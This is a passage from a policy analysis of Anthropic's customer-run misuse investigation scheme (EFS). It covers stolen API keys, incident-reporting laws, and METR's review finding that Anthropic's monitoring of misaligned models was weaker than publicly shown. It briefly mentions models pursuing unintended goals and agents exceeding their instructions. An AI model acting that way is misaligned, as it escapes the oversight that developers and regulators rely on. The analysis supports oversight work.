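Companies that investigate themselves are tempted to accept a convenient explanation. When a bank investigates fraud by its staff, a regulator or an auditor may later review the investigation. Anthropic's public description of EFS mentions no such outside check.

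Supporters can answer that a Safety Case leaves evidence. If a bank ignored an alert and the victim later sued, the bank's managers would have to explain why. This is a deterrent for a regulated company, but only if the alert and the conversations still exist. Anthropic could strengthen the deterrent by requiring customers to keep both until they have closed the Safety Case.

Uneven skill is mainly a problem for smaller organisations. Wells Fargo has specialists for stolen credentials and insider risk, while a small drug company may have three people who run all its computers. The small company could hire an outside security firm, but outsiders would then read its conversations, which it probably joined EFS to avoid. It might be better to let the company ask Anthropic for help with a single case and send only the relevant text.

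The most serious objection is that investigators lose the ability to link misuse across customers. Suppose a gang has stolen keys from ten companies, and each company independently has a 60% chance of noticing and acting. On average, the gang keeps four keys, and the chance that it loses all ten is only 0.6%. If one investigator could see all ten accounts, the first discovery might lead to the other nine.

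Anthropic can still make some of these links under EFS. When customers buy Claude directly, their requests arrive at Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can presumably record each request's key, time and internet address. If a bank confirms a theft, Anthropic could look for the same address in other customers' traffic without reading any conversations. This would catch a careless gang, but a skilled one would use different addresses. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider would probably have to do the search.

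Customers can also warn each other. Banks have the Analysis and Resilience Center, and Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Anthropic says the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with more organisations outside its membership. These channels are useful only if the first victim reports what happened, which is another reason to make customers answer serious alerts.

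Anthropic's public threat reports would probably lose some cases too. The loss may be small at first, because nearly all the misuse in its September report involved models that the retention rule doesn't cover. But EFS customers are attractive targets and use Anthropic's most capable models, so other companies would most like to know about attacks on these customers.

### Can Anthropic still meet incident-reporting laws?

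Three sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to public authorities.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
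| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| The EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the Act; between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

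None of these rules was written with EFS in mind, so how they apply to it is a matter of interpretation.

Most Safety Cases would fall far below the threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thief's questions about a retailer's network wouldn't qualify. In the EU, however, a successful attack on a hospital system might count as a serious incident.

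The deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Suppose an agent disrupts a power company's control systems, and the company investigates for three weeks before telling Anthropic that Claude was involved. Under the EU code, Anthropic would then have two days to send its first report, so it could meet the deadline and still report to the authorities more than three weeks after the disruption.

Anthropic can therefore probably comply with the deadlines without reading customers' conversations. But it has less to report when it learns less, which is a poor result for laws meant to give governments early warning. The power company may have to report the disruption under other rules, but it might not mention the AI model.

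California also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, before it announced EFS. If the framework's procedures rely on Anthropic staff being able to read suspicious conversations, Anthropic needs a different procedure for EFS customers.

The EU rules are more demanding after an incident. The Act requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents. Under the code, they should also analyse the cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Under EFS, the customer has that text, so Anthropic could send a first report based on classifier results and what the customer tells it, but would need the customer's help to complete the analysis.

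A contract could solve much of this problem by requiring the customer to tell Anthropic promptly about a serious incident, preserve the relevant conversations, and give them either to Anthropic or directly to the authority. Neither option would give Anthropic routine access to the customer's conversations. A law firm might prefer to go directly to the authority, because it could then argue about legal privilege without first showing Anthropic the documents.

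### What outside reviewers and risk reports can add

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

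METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review applies only indirectly to customer traffic. It concerns models that misbehave, so it is relevant to agents that exceed their instructions but not to thieves or dishonest employees. It also covers the situation in July, before Anthropic announced EFS, so it can't show whether customers investigate well. But it weakens the argument that data is safest with Anthropic because Anthropic will notice any problem. If the risk was low mainly because the models had limited ability, monitoring becomes more important with each stronger model.

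Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't explain how leaving investigation to customers affects the company's own assessment of risk. Anthropic's risk reports, which it lets independent experts review, would be a good place to explain this. The company publishes them every three to six months, so the next one after August's should appear by February 2027. That report could include how much Fable traffic has no cross-request monitoring under interim ZDR and how many EFS alerts customers have investigated. Anthropic would have to ask its customers for the information behind the second figure.
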